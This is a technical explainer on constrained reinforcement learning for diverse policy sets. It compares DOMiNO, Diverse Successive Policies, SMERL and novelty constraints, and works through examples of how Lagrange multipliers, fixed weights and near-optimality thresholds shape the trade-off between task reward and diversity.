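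The combined reward is bounded only if both of its parts are. The walker's task reward lies between 0 and 1, and the 2021 method also rescales the diversity reward to this range. Features that match the earlier policy's average get 0, features with no overlap get 1, and an exponential curve then magnifies small differences near 0. The printed formula for the curve, (1 − e^(−3x))/(1 − e³), where x is the rescaled reward, has a negative denominator, which would flip the reward's sign. Replacing e³ with e^(−3) makes the curve rise from 0 to 1, as the method requires. DOMiNO's published code omits this curve and divides the diversity reward by the number of features.

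### How fast the weight moves

Suppose the reference policy has a value of 1.0 and α is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.9. Another policy has a value of 0.95 and a μ of 0. The margin is 0.05 and the slope of the loss is 0.25 · 0.05 = 0.0125, so μ must decrease. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 would lower it by only 0.0000125.

DOMiNO uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of recent slopes. The first step therefore has a size of almost exactly 0.001, whatever the margin. μ becomes −0.001, and the task weight drops from 0.5 to 0.49975. If the policy's value had been 0.85 instead, the slope would have been −0.0125, and μ would have risen to 0.001, raising the task weight to 0.50025.

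Adam also averages recent slopes, so it doesn't change direction immediately. If the value is 0.95 at the first update and 0.85 from then on, Adam with its usual settings needs three updates at 0.85 to bring μ back above 0.

A task weight of 0.12 requires μ = ln(0.12/0.88), or about −2. At 0.001 per step, μ would take roughly 2,000 steps to get there from 0. If the policy stays at 0.95, it takes closer to 2,400, because the sigmoid's slope falls by more than half as μ decreases, and Adam takes smaller steps because it still scales them by the earlier, larger slopes. By then diversity has 88% of the weight, and reversing the change would take thousands more updates.

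This slowness can cause overshoot. When a policy reaches the threshold, its multiplier is still high from earlier failures, so training continues to favour the task. Later the multiplier may fall too far, and the policy drops below the threshold again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that the ordinary update is a form of "integral control", meaning it responds to the accumulated error. They dampen the swings by adding one term for the current error and another for how fast it is changing. The DOMiNO paper cites them for its bounded multiplier but keeps the ordinary update.

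A recent comparison gives some support to the extra terms. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) trained agents to reach a goal in a maze while limiting their steps in dangerous cells. In a one-room maze, two methods with these terms reached the goal safely in over 80% of attempts by the end of training, compared with about 70% for two methods without them. But the algorithms also differed in other ways, and one of the methods without the terms did better in larger mazes.

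Another way to steady training is to update the multiplier less often. The 2021 method updated it once every 30 environment steps, and Braun and colleagues also update it only at set intervals.

### DOMiNO's training loop

The inputs to DOMiNO's shared network are the current observation and the number z of a policy. On top of the shared lower layers are three outputs, or "heads". The policy head gives the action probabilities, one value head predicts future task reward, and the other predicts future diversity reward. Zahavy and colleagues describe a cycle that works as follows:

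1. At the start of an episode, the program picks z at random from 1 to n, with equal probability, and uses that policy until the episode ends. Many copies of the environment run in parallel.
2. It stores the observations, actions, task rewards and features together with z. Each training batch combines 600 stored sequences with 6 new ones, all 40 steps long.
3. For each step in the batch, it computes the diversity reward from the features at that step and the running feature averages of policy z and its nearest neighbour.
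4. It computes two *advantages* for each action, one for task reward and one for diversity reward. An advantage is how much better an action turned out than the value head predicted.
5. It combines them with the policy's current weights: δ = σ(μ) · δₑ + (1 − σ(μ)) · δ_d.
6. It updates the network so that actions with a positive combined advantage become more likely and the value heads predict more accurately. A small bonus for random action choices keeps the policies exploring.
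7. It updates every multiplier except the reference policy's, then updates the running averages of reward and features for the next round.

Suppose an action has a task advantage of −0.2 and a diversity advantage of 0.1. With a task weight of 0.12 and a diversity weight of 0.88, the combined advantage is −0.024 + 0.088 = 0.064, so the action becomes more likely. With the weights swapped, it is −0.176 + 0.012 = −0.164, so the action becomes less likely. The stored sequences come from older versions of the policies, so DOMiNO calculates the advantages with V-trace, which corrects for the difference between the older and current policies.

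The loss printed in the paper has a plus sign before the policy term. Minimising it as written would make good actions less likely, so the sign should be a minus.

Combining two advantages has the same effect as combining the rewards first and predicting a single value. Zahavy and colleagues found that using two value heads was more stable because the two values can have different scales. Two heads also help when the multiplier changes, because a single head would predict the total mixed reward, and its predictions would become wrong even if the policy stayed the same.

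Girstl and colleagues identify this problem in their baseline, which learns a single value function for the combined reward and cost. Their main method keeps reward and cost separate and uses the multiplier only when choosing an action. In the two-room maze, it learned to reach the goal safely much sooner, although the baseline improved a lot with longer training. The main method also uses successor features, so separating the values may not explain the whole gap. In DOMiNO, separate heads solve only part of the problem because the diversity reward changes as the policies change.

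The paper fixes the reference policy's multiplier at 1 so that the policy receives only task reward. In the bounded form, however, σ(1) is about 0.73, which would leave 27% of the weight on diversity. The published code avoids this by setting the reference policy's diversity reward to zero. The policy then trains on 0.73 times the task reward, and this scaling doesn't change which policy is best.

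### Fast and slow averages

In the Control Suite, the running average of a policy's value keeps 90% of its old figure at each update, and the running average of its features keeps 99%. A measurement loses half its influence on the value average after about 7 updates, and on the feature average after about 69.

The value average has to change quickly so that the constraint reflects the policy's recent performance. Suppose a policy's average is 0.95 when its actual value drops to 0.85. The average falls below the threshold of 0.9 after 7 updates, and only then does the slope of the loss favour the task reward. At the slower rate, this would take 69 updates. The feature averages should be steadier, so that the diversity reward doesn't make the policies swing back and forth. For BipedalWalker, a different two-legged simulation, Zahavy and colleagues slowed both averages by a factor of about a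 hundred but kept the value average ten times as fast as the feature average.

Running averages work well when a policy settles into a steady pattern early in an episode, as the walker does. For other cases, the DOMiNO paper offers a variant in which an extra head predicts discounted successor features, the discounted sum of future features from the current state. These predictions replace the feature averages in the diversity reward, and the value head for task reward replaces the running average of value in the constraint.

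On the standing task, the variant performed about as well as the original. This seems to conflict with the 2021 finding that discounting reduced diversity by overemphasising the start of each trajectory. The variant may avoid this problem because it makes a new prediction at every state, so no single part of the trajectory dominates. The paper attributes the similar results to how quickly the walker settles. An environment where settling takes much longer would be a better test.

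### One after another or all at once

Diverse Successive Policies has a simpler structure. After training the reference policy, it measures that policy's successor features and uses them to define a diversity reward for the second policy. The second policy trains with its own multiplier until its training budget runs out. The algorithm then measures the second policy's successor features, adds the policy to the set, defines a new diversity reward and starts again with a fresh network.

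Training a set of eight policies in the 2021 experiments took eight million environment steps in total, and a ninth would have taken another million. Each policy starts from scratch, so it can't use what earlier policies learned about keeping their balance.

DOMiNO's shared layers can learn such skills once for all the policies. Zahavy and colleagues argue that this lets parallel training use experience more efficiently. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't report a direct comparison. It lists 20 million "learner frames" for its Control Suite runs. For ten policies, that is more per policy than in 2021, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. Sharing also has a possible drawback, since an update that improves one policy can change the others.

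The sequential method has practical advantages. The diversity reward stays fixed while a policy trains, so only the multiplier changes the combined reward. A user can also look at the policies trained so far and decide whether to train another, whereas DOMiNO needs the set size in advance. Adding an eleventh policy to a DOMiNO set of ten means training again with a larger network input.

The main drawback is that finished policies can't move to make room for new ones. Suppose one feature between 0 and 1 describes behaviour, the first policy is at 0, and each new policy goes as far as possible from its nearest neighbour. The second goes to 1, the third to 0.5 and the fourth to 0.25 or 0.75, which leaves two gaps of 0.25. With DOMiNO's repulsive reward, the third policy would move as the fourth approached, and the four could end up evenly spaced, with gaps of a third. But the reference policy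 receives no diversity reward, so only the others can move apart from it.

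## Why not add the two rewards with fixed weights, or switch diversity on and off?

A Lagrange multiplier needs a learning rate, a running estimate of each policy's value and a reference policy to set the threshold. The simplest alternative is to use fixed weights, c_e for the task reward and 1 − c_e for the diversity reward.

### What a fixed weight can reach

In the three-action example, let the first policy be "always A", with successor features ψ_A = (1, 0, 0). A second policy maximises

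c_e · v + (1 − c_e) · ½ ‖ψ − ψ_A‖²

"Always A" has a value of 1 and a distance of 0, so it scores c_e. "Always B" scores 0.9c_e + (1 − c_e), or 1 − 0.1c_e, and "always C" scores 1 − 0.5c_e. B therefore beats C for any c_e above 0. B beats A when 1 − 0.1c_e is greater than c_e, so B wins when c_e is below 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and A wins when it is higher.

A mixture of A and B never scores higher than the better of the two, because the value is linear and the squared distance is convex. At the switching point, A and B both score 0.909, but a policy that takes each half the time scores 0.886.

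This is not a problem when α = 0.9, because "always B" is the most different policy that the threshold allows, and any c_e between 0 and 0.909 finds it. When α = 0.95, the most different policy allowed takes A and B half the time each and has a value of 0.95. No c_e produces this policy, because a fixed weight gives a value of either 0.9 or 1.0.

The switching point also depends on the units of the features. Doubling every feature quadruples the squared distance and moves the switching point from 0.909 to 0.976, but an α of 0.9 still means 90% of the best value.

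Training may not even find the better of the two ends, because the result depends on the starting point as well as the weight. Suppose the second policy takes B a fraction b of the time and A otherwise. B then earns 2b more diversity reward than A and 0.1 less task reward, so training moves towards B only if 2b(1 − c_e) is greater than 0.1c_e. With c_e = 0.9, b has to be above 0.45, and a policy that starts below this moves to "always A" even though "always B" has the higher score. With c_e = 0.5, b only has to be above 0.05.

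An adaptive multiplier can get a policy past this barrier because the task weight keeps falling while the policy is above the threshold. Even a policy that takes B only 1% of the time starts taking it more often once the task weight drops below one sixth.

Fixed weights work better when the diversity reward switches off on its own, as the Van der Waals reward does at its target distance ℓ₀. In the example, adding this reward to the task reward with equal weights and ℓ₀ = 0.7 can lead to a policy that takes B about 48% of the time and has a value of 0.95. Zahavy and colleagues tried the same sum on the standing walker, without a constraint. The target distance controlled the diversity, and with ℓ₀ = 0.25, sets of different sizes all had a diversity score of about 0.25. But task reward fell as the sets grew, and with large target distances only the small sets kept their performance. Without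 a threshold on task reward, a target distance that is too large can lower it.

### The scalarization fallacy

Zahavy and colleagues also have a theoretical objection to fixed weights, which they take from Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). A constrained problem has an optimal multiplier, but putting that multiplier into the reward and running an ordinary algorithm doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Szepesvári calls the belief that it does the "scalarization fallacy", where "scalarization" means combining several objectives into one number.

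The search for a third policy in the three-action example, with α = 0.9, shows how fixed weights can fail. With the multiplier μ fixed at its optimal value of 1, the combined reward is 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C. The policy that solves the constrained problem, (0.8, 0, 0.2), maximises this reward, but so do "always C", whose value of 0.5 is far below the threshold, and "always A", which repeats the first policy. An ordinary algorithm could return any of the three.

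The problem is general because an MDP with a single fixed reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained MDP may not. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well on average, but if the opponent can respond, the only safe strategy is to play all three equally often too. Similarly, the right policy is one under which the multiplier stays the same.

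The fallacy therefore means only that we can't rely on the correct weight alone to produce the correct policy. Fixed weights can still work when the constrained solution is the only policy that maximises the weighted sum. If both weights are positive, no other policy can have both a higher value and a higher diversity than one that maximises the sum.

The DOMiNO paper uses the fallacy to argue that fixed weights can't solve its constrained problem in general. The conclusion is right, but the squared distance causes a worse failure than the fallacy describes. With ordinary rewards, the correct mixture at least ties for the highest score at some weight. With the squared distance and α = 0.95, it scores lower than "always A" or "always B" at every weight. This problem, known as a duality gap, also affects an adaptive multiplier and limits what can be proved about DOMiNO.

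Training usually includes a small bonus for random actions, which breaks ties between policies. If this bonus is 0.01 times the entropy of the action probabilities, a fixed μ of 1.028 gives almost exactly the right mixture in the search for the third policy, with 20% C. But a μ of 1 gives 50% C and a value of 0.75, while a μ of 1.05 gives 8% C and a value of 0.96. A fixed weight can therefore work here only if the user finds it to within about 1%.

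Adapting the multiplier can succeed where fixing it fails because the policy changes gradually and the multiplier adjusts as it does. Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should change faster than the policy. When he simulated a problem with one state and two actions this way, the policy settled at the right mixture. When the policy changed faster, it kept swinging between the two actions. He says that most papers that use two speeds make the policy faster, and that he hasn't seen a complete analysis of the case where the multiplier is faster.

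DOMiNO's multiplier has a learning rate of 0.001 and its network has one of 0.0001. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a tiny change to all of the network's many parameters can alter the policy a lot. The multiplier's higher rate therefore doesn't establish that DOMiNO follows the recommended order.

Constraints also have a drawback. In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be best wherever an episode starts, but with constraints the best policy can depend on how often episodes start in each state. Szepesvári shows this with a two-state example. The agent can stay in the left state or move to the right one, and moving earns task reward but counts against the constraint. The best policy stays in the left state a third of the time if 60% of episodes start there, and three quarters of the time if 80% do. Shakerinava et al. (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, likewise conclude that optimal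 policies in constrained MDPs lack many of the desirable properties they have with a single reward.

### Switching diversity on and off

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes SMERL ("structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning"), a method between fixed weights and a multiplier. SMERL first trains an ordinary agent and takes that agent's return, the total reward in an episode, as the best achievable. It then trains several policies that always receive the task reward. If an episode's return is within a margin ε of the best, the policy also receives a diversity bonus at every step of that episode, equal to DIAYN's classifier reward multiplied by a fixed weight c_d.

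Zahavy and colleagues added a variant called "reverse SMERL", which always gives the diversity reward and adds the task reward only when a policy is below the threshold. Their printed objective lacks a minus sign, so it rewards policies for falling below the threshold, but the reward they derive from it is correct.

The table shows the reward that each scheme gives on either side of the threshold:

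| Scheme | Policy meets the threshold | Policy is below it | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | c_e · rₑ + (1 − c_e) · r_d | the same | c_e |
| SMERL | rₑ + c_d · r_d | rₑ | α (or ε), c_d |
| Reverse SMERL | c_d · r_d | rₑ + c_d · r_d | α, c_d |
| DOMiNO | σ(μ) · rₑ + (1 − σ(μ)) · r_d, with μ falling | the same, with μ rising | α |

The search for the third policy also shows why c_d matters. When SMERL's bonus is on, the reward is 1 − 0.5c_d for A and 0.5 for C. If c_d is below 1, A is better, so the policy stays at "always A" and adds nothing to the set. If c_d is above 1, the policy shifts towards C until it falls below the threshold. The bonus then switches off and the policy moves back towards A, so it hovers around the right mixture.

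Reverse SMERL needs the opposite, a c_d below 1. Below the threshold, its reward is also 1 − 0.5c_d for A and 0.5 for C, and the policy recovers only if A's reward is higher. If c_d is above 1, the policy settles on "always C", with a value of 0.5. With a poorly chosen c_d, SMERL therefore loses diversity and reverse SMERL loses performance. The cutoff for c_d is 1 divided by the optimal multiplier, which DOMiNO searches for during training and which can differ for each policy.

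Kumar and colleagues chose their settings by testing weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10 and margins of 10%, 20% and 30% on one simulated running task, with one random seed. A weight of 10 and a margin of 10% worked best, but 10 was the largest weight they tried, so a larger one might work better. With five policies, the classifier bonus is at most ln 5, or about 1.6, per step, and a weight of 10 raises that maximum to about 16. The running task's reward is minus the distance to a target three units away, so the diversity bonus can easily dominate it when switched on.

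Their results suggest that the switch doesn't always keep policies within the margin. On the running task, the five policies in one reported run scored −72, −77, −86, −87 and −133 in the unchanged environment. If the best achievable return was about −72, a 10% margin would put the threshold near −80, and three of the five would miss it. By the same estimate, one of five walker policies narrowly missed the threshold and all five policies for a one-legged hopper met it. These checks are rough because the paper doesn't give the returns of the agents that set the thresholds.

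Kumar and colleagues also compared SMERL with a plain sum of the task reward and the classifier bonus. SMERL matched or beat the sum in most tests in changed environments, but the sum did better when the walker's motors failed.

### The comparison on the standing walker

Zahavy and colleagues compared all four schemes on the standing walker, using ten policies and five random seeds. Every scheme used DOMiNO's repulsive reward, so they differed only in how they balanced it against the task reward. When the results were plotted by task reward and diversity score, the best sets lay along a frontier where more of one meant less of the other.

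With fixed weights, the results jumped from high diversity and low task reward to low diversity and high task reward, with little in between. DOMiNO's sets of policies lay on the frontier and moved smoothly along it as α changed. SMERL reached the frontier with some values of c_d but fell short of it with others.

The best c_d for SMERL also depended on the number of policies. Zahavy and colleagues tuned it to 0.5 for sets of ten. At every other set size they tried, all the policies maximised only task reward and the set had no diversity, whatever the value of α.

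The barrier described earlier for fixed weights might be responsible, because SMERL never reduces the weight of the task reward and the repulsive reward is tiny when policies are nearly identical. In the three-action example with c_d = 0.5, a second policy moves towards B only if it already takes B more than 10% of the time. The barrier doesn't explain why sets of ten got past it when smaller sets didn't, and neither does the paper.

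This comparison is fairly good evidence that an adaptive weight is easier to tune than a fixed one, but it doesn't show that DOMiNO is better than SMERL as Kumar and colleagues designed it. Their version used a classifier bonus and a different learning algorithm, whereas Zahavy and colleagues rebuilt only the switch inside their own agent. The task, standing, is also simple. Zahavy and colleagues say that they don't compare DOMiNO with earlier work or claim that one method is better. When they tried more values of c_d in changed environments, SMERL with c_d = 1 did about as well as DOMiNO.

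Besides α, DOMiNO has settings for the multiplier's learning rate and the speeds of the running averages. Zahavy and colleagues used a different α and different speeds for BipedalWalker. An entirely fair comparison would count the effort of choosing all these settings as well as the effort of choosing c_d.

### Setting a minimum novelty instead

The constraint can also be reversed, so that training maximises task reward while keeping each new policy sufficiently different from the earlier ones. In *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020) measure how much a policy's action probabilities differ from those of each earlier policy in the states it visits. The smallest of these differences is the policy's novelty, and its running average must stay above a minimum, r₀. By default, r₀ is the average difference between policies from ordinary training runs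 with different random seeds.

One of their two methods uses the novelty gradient only when a policy's novelty is below the minimum, r₀. The other, Interior Policy Differentiation, ends an episode as soon as the running average of novelty falls below r₀, except during a grace period at the start. The policy can't earn further reward in that episode, so it learns to stay different without a separate diversity reward.

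Sun and colleagues trained ten ordinary policies for each of three simulated bodies, then ten new policies with each method. Each new policy had to differ from the ordinary ones and from all the new ones before it. The average returns were:

| | Ordinary training | Fixed-weight sum | Interior Policy Differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1292 | 1253 | 2536 |
| Walker2d | 2196 | 1992 | 2282 |
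| HalfCheetah | 1127 | 1091 | 1875 |

The fixed-weight sum scored below ordinary training on all three bodies. This result, from outside DeepMind, adds to the evidence against fixed weights. Interior Policy Differentiation did better than ordinary training, even though it had to satisfy an extra constraint. Sun and colleagues explain that ordinary hopper policies tend to get stuck on the same poor solution of jumping as far as possible and then ending the episode. The novelty constraint keeps later policies away from that solution. The gain therefore depends on ordinary training having room for improvement. Raising r₀ too far lowered performance, because policies that were different enough became hard to find.

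*Diversity for Contingency* (2023) applies a similar constraint directly to actions. In each state, a new policy may not take actions that any earlier policy was likely to take. It still maximises task reward, so there is no diversity reward to weigh against it. But different actions don't always lead to different behaviour. If two buttons open the same door, a policy that presses the second one counts as new. Successor features based on the door's position would treat the two policies as the same.

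Another method, from Zihan Zhou and colleagues in 2022, measures each trajectory's novelty and switches between task reward and diversity reward during training.

In the three-action example, banning the actions of earlier policies gives "always A", then "always B", then "always C". The third policy is completely different from the other two but has only half the best value, so the threshold at α = 0.9 would reject it. A minimum novelty makes sense when the user needs distinct strategies and can accept lower scores, or when ordinary training keeps finding the same poor solution, whose value would set the threshold too low. A near-optimality threshold is better when every policy must perform well, as with a robot that mustn't fall over. It's also easier to choose in advance, because a percentage of the best score means much the same on any task with non-negative rewards, whereas a suitable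 r₀ depends on how the method measures novelty.

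## How is the near-optimality threshold set, and how does it shape the trade-off?

The near-optimality threshold is αv*, where the user chooses α and the method estimates v*, the best value. Underestimating v* lets weak policies meet the threshold, while overestimating it leaves little or no room for diversity.

### Estimating the best value

Both DeepMind methods use the reference policy's value as v*. Diverse Successive Policies finishes training that policy before it starts the others, so the estimate stays fixed. For DOMiNO, Zahavy and colleagues use a running average of the reference policy's value, which starts at 0. With an α of 0.9, the threshold is 360 when the average is 400 and rises to 900 if the average later reaches 1000. Policies can therefore start to differ before any of them performs the task well. If the threshold were fixed at 900, they would train mostly on the task until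 they came close to that value.

The moving estimate is only as good as the reference policy, which acts in one episode in ten when the set has ten policies. The reference policy also shares a network with nine policies trained for a different objective. Suppose these conditions keep its return at 950, when separate training would reach 1000. The threshold, at 90% of the estimate, is then 855, so every policy can pass with 85.5% of the true best value. The run would not reveal the problem, because the algorithm compares the policies only with each other.

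Zahavy and colleagues also tried setting v* to the highest value of any policy in the set. The results were roughly the same, because the reference policy usually had the highest value. That makes sense at an α of 0.9, where the other policies can earn a tenth less task reward in exchange for diversity.

The variant could matter more when ordinary training gets stuck, as it did with Sun and colleagues' hopper. Ordinary training averaged 1292 there, so a reference policy at that level would give a threshold of 1163 with α = 0.9. If one policy in the set then reached 2536, the average under their novelty constraint, the variant would raise the threshold to 2282. When α is close to 1, however, the variant can set the threshold too high, because the highest of ten noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. If all ten policies have a true value of 1000 and the estimates have a standard deviation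 of 20, the highest estimate averages about 1031.

SMERL's estimate comes from a baseline agent that Kumar and colleagues train beforehand in the ordinary way. The threshold is fixed, so diversity training can't lower it. However, the baseline comes from a single training run, so an unusually good or bad run shifts the threshold for every policy. Kumar and colleagues report six hours of training for every agent on the walker and hopper tasks, so training the baseline roughly doubles the time needed for a first SMERL run.

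Their paper describes the baseline as the trained agent's maximum return in the main text, but as its final performance in the appendix. The difference matters if returns vary between episodes, because SMERL's switch depends on individual episodes. If "maximum" means the return of the agent's best episode, a policy exactly as good as the trained agent would often fall short of the baseline.

### The ratios in use

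Kumar and colleagues used the 10% margin they had chosen on the running task for all three of their locomotion tasks, and a 5% margin for a navigation task. The settings for the three methods are:

| Method | Estimate of v* | Task | Permitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Successive Policies | Finished first policy | Control Suite | 10% |
| DOMiNO | Reference policy's running average | Control Suite | 10% |
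| DOMiNO | Reference policy's running average | BipedalWalker | 30% |
| SMERL | Separately trained agent | Locomotion | 10% |
| SMERL | Separately trained agent | Navigation | 5% |

On the running task, Kumar and colleagues also found that policies trained with a 10% margin coped better with changed environments than those trained with 20% or 30%. The margin mattered more when an obstacle blocked the way than when a force pushed the body. These tests used one random seed and didn't include margins below 10%, which might have worked better.

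The 5% threshold in SMERL's navigation task is unexplained, but the results show that allowing a small loss can be enough to produce diverse policies. In the task, a point moves from one corner of a square arena to a goal near the opposite corner. Without a diversity reward, nearly all its paths were straight lines. SMERL's six policies took visibly different routes, because a slightly curved path is only slightly longer.

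The DOMiNO paper doesn't explain its default ratios. For the tests in changed environments, Zahavy and colleagues say they chose the setting farthest towards the top right of a plot of task reward against diversity, which for DOMiNO was α = 0.9. But DOMiNO's results lie along a frontier, so no setting is farthest in both directions, and choosing one still requires a judgement about how much reward a given amount of diversity is worth.

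BipedalWalker may have needed a looser ratio because it was harder to train on. Zahavy and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower and 2.5 times as many training frames for it. This is a guess, and comparing 0.7 and 0.9 directly on that task would be more informative.

### A percentage depends on where zero is

Suppose the best policy scores 1000 over 1000 steps. An α of 0.9 sets the threshold at 900 and permits a loss of 100. Adding 1 to the reward at every step gives every policy 1000 more points, so the order of the policies and the differences between them stay the same. But the best value is now 2000, so the threshold rises to 1800 and the permitted loss doubles to 200. A policy that scored 850 and failed now scores 1850 and passes.

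In general, adding c to each of T steps changes the permitted loss to

(1 − α) · (v* + cT)

Subtracting a positive constant from every reward makes the constraint tighter. When v* reaches 0, only optimal policies satisfy the constraint for any α below 1, and when v* is negative, no policy does. For example, with v* = −100 and α = 0.9, the threshold is −90, which is higher than any policy can achieve.

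In this case, every policy other than the reference would stay below the threshold, so its multiplier would keep rising and its weight on task reward would approach 1. The user would get a set of policies with good returns but little diversity and, because DOMiNO wouldn't report an error, might conclude that the task has only one good solution. When Grillotti and colleagues describe DOMiNO's rule, they avoid this problem by assuming that the reference policy's value is positive.

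A fixed gap, such as 100 points, has the opposite weakness. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect it, but multiplying the reward does. The table compares the two rules on the same task, with all losses converted to the original points:

| Version of the reward | Best value | Loss permitted by α = 0.9 | Loss permitted by a gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 added at every step | 2000 | 200 | 100 |
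| 1.1 subtracted at every step | −100 | No policy passes | 100 |
| Every reward multiplied by 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

This comparison assumes that every episode has the same length, as in the Control Suite. If a fall ends the episode early, adding a constant also rewards staying upright longer, which can change the best policy.

SMERL sets its threshold by subtracting a percentage of the best return. Like a ratio, this fails when returns are negative, as they are on two of Kumar and colleagues' tasks. If the best return on the running task is −72, subtracting 10% of it gives a threshold of −64.8, which is above the best return. They presumably subtracted 10% of its absolute value, or 7.2 points, which gives a threshold of −79.2.

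Even then, the margin is much tighter than it sounds. A body that never moves stays three units from the target for 500 steps and scores −1500, so the permitted loss of 7.2 points is only 0.5% of the difference between not moving and the best return. If the reward were 3 minus the distance, the best return would be 1428 and the threshold about 1285. The worst of the five policies described earlier would then score 1367, so all five would pass instead of only two.

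One remedy is to measure the ratio from a baseline policy with value v₀:

v ≥ v₀ + α · (v* − v₀)

With "not moving" as the baseline and α = 0.9, the threshold for the running task is −1500 + 0.9 · 1428, or about −215. Under this rule, adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which policies pass. The rule still requires an arbitrary choice of baseline, since "not moving" and "moving at random" would give different thresholds. Neither Zahavy's group nor Kumar and colleagues use it.

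An ordinary ratio is reasonable for the walker because its scores are on a fixed scale from 0 to 1000. On a task with penalties, a user should check the sign of v* and work out the permitted loss in points before choosing α.

Grillotti and colleagues' own method avoids estimating v*. It gives a policy a target for its average features and maximises task reward while keeping those features within a distance δ of the target. δ is therefore set in the features' units rather than the reward's. In five of their six tasks, δ is about 1% of a feature's range, such as 0.1 metres per second for velocities between −5 and 5. For the foot contacts of a four-legged body, it is 10%. This approach suits a user who wants particular behaviours, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum return, because even the best policy for some targets may perform badly.

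### How much diversity a given loss permits

The three-action example shows what a threshold permits before training comes into it. The actions A, B and C pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and the first policy is "always A". Let the second policy take B a fraction b of the time and C a fraction c. Its value is 1 − 0.1b − 0.5c, so it meets the threshold if

0.1b + 0.5c ≤ 1 − α

Its squared distance from "always A" is

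(b + c)² + b² + c²

This function is convex, so its maximum lies at a corner of the permitted region. One corner is "always A", where the distance is 0. For α between 0.9 and 1, the other two corners spend the whole permitted loss on a single action:

- With B alone, b = 10(1 − α) and the squared distance is 2b² = 200(1 − α)².
- With C alone, c = 2(1 − α) and the squared distance is 2c² = 8(1 − α)².

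B is the better choice because the same loss produces 25 times the squared distance. At α = 0.9, b reaches 1 and the squared distance reaches 2. No two policies in this MDP can be farther apart, so lowering α further doesn't move the second policy any farther from the first.

Now suppose the set contains "always A" and "always B", and α is between 0.5 and 0.9. A third policy takes the three actions with probabilities (a, b, c). Its squared distances from the other two are

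to "always A": (1 − a)² + b² + c²

to "always B": a² + (1 − b)² + c²

The first minus the second is 2(b − a). The policy's nearest neighbour is therefore "always A" if it takes A more often than B, and "always B" if it takes B more often. The line a = b divides the permitted region into two parts. The distance to the nearest neighbour is convex within each part, so only the corners need checking. The best corner is where this line meets the threshold.

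On that line, a and b both equal (1 − c)/2. The loss is then 0.05(1 − c) + 0.5c, and setting it equal to 1 − α gives

c = (0.95 − α)/0.45

Both squared distances simplify to 0.5 + 1.5c². At α = 0.9, c is 1/9, so the best third policy is (4/9, 4/9, 1/9), with a squared distance of about 0.52. At α = 0.5, c is 1, so the best third policy is "always C", with a squared distance of 2. The full results are:

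| α | Second policy, with "always A" in the set | Third policy, with "always A" and "always B" in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | – |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The third column has no entries for 0.99 and 0.95 because "always B" fails those thresholds. For two policies, all the benefit comes from lowering α from 1 to 0.9. The third policy gains little at first and gains most as α falls from 0.7 to 0.5. A value of α that works well for a small set can therefore be too strict for a larger one, even on the same task.

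With three policies at the corners of the triangle, a fourth is as far as possible from its nearest neighbor when it takes each action a third of the time, at a squared distance of 0.67 from all three. Its value is 0.8, well above a threshold of 0.5. Lowering α further wouldn't increase the distance, because no point in the triangle is farther from all three corners.

The example also depends on B, a very different action that earns only 0.1 less reward. Without B, the best second policy at α = 0.9 would take C a fifth of the time, at a squared distance of 0.08 instead of 2. No choice of α can create a good alternative if the task has none. In their 2021 experiments, Zahavy and colleagues found many cases where the only way to earn diversity reward was to give up task reward. Their method then returns good policies that are hardly diverse. They see this as an advantage over a fixed weighting,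 which might swing between the two rewards and produce nothing useful.

### The sweeps on the walker

Zahavy and colleagues tested whether DOMiNO follows the same pattern on a simulated body. They varied α from 0.5 to 0.9 and tried several set sizes and target distances. Their plots show return against diversity score, and each point combines five random seeds.

On the standing task with the repulsive reward, policy sets of different sizes had roughly the same return at the same threshold α. The Lagrange multiplier therefore didn't need retuning for larger sets, whereas SMERL's diversity weight did in the same agent. Lowering α increased diversity at each set size. Larger sets had lower diversity scores, as expected when more policies share the same space.

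The Van der Waals reward, which sets a target distance ℓ₀ between neighbours, gave similar results with ℓ₀ = 1, producing sets that met the threshold and became more diverse as α fell. In a test that varied both α and ℓ₀ for sets of ten policies, the results formed a grid, with α controlling the return and ℓ₀ controlling the diversity. A user could therefore ask for policies with about 80% of the best return and a chosen spacing. The repulsive reward doesn't allow this, because it always pushes policies as far apart as the threshold permits.

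Only so many policies fit in the permitted region at a given spacing, so the grid can't extend indefinitely. In the three-action example with α = 0.9, only three policies fit at a spacing of 0.7, because the permitted triangle is long and thin: "always A", "always B" and an equal mixture of the two. With α = 0.5, all policies pass, and six fit at the same spacing: the three corners and the midpoints between them. If the user asks for more policies than fit, α and the set size determine the spacing, and ℓ₀ has no effect.

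Zahavy and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why larger sets of policies earned less task reward in their runs with the Van der Waals reward and no constraint. If the space of good policies has a fixed volume, more policies fit inside it when ℓ₀ is smaller. Without a constraint, those that don't fit move to regions with lower reward. When the threshold applies, crowding should reduce the spacing between policies instead of their return.

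Zahavy and colleagues expect policies at the target distance to concentrate on the task. In the three-action example with ℓ₀ = 0.7, a second policy can reach the target by giving up only about 0.05 of task value, so lowering α from 0.9 to 0.5 should not make it give up more. In the grid, however, the walker's return still depended on α.

One possible reason is that ten policies had to give up reward to reach the target distances. Another is that the multiplier keeps falling while a policy is above its threshold, so the weight on task reward may become so small that random variation in training matters more. Policies can then lose return without becoming more diverse. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, it is risky to set α much lower than necessary and rely on ℓ₀ to preserve performance.

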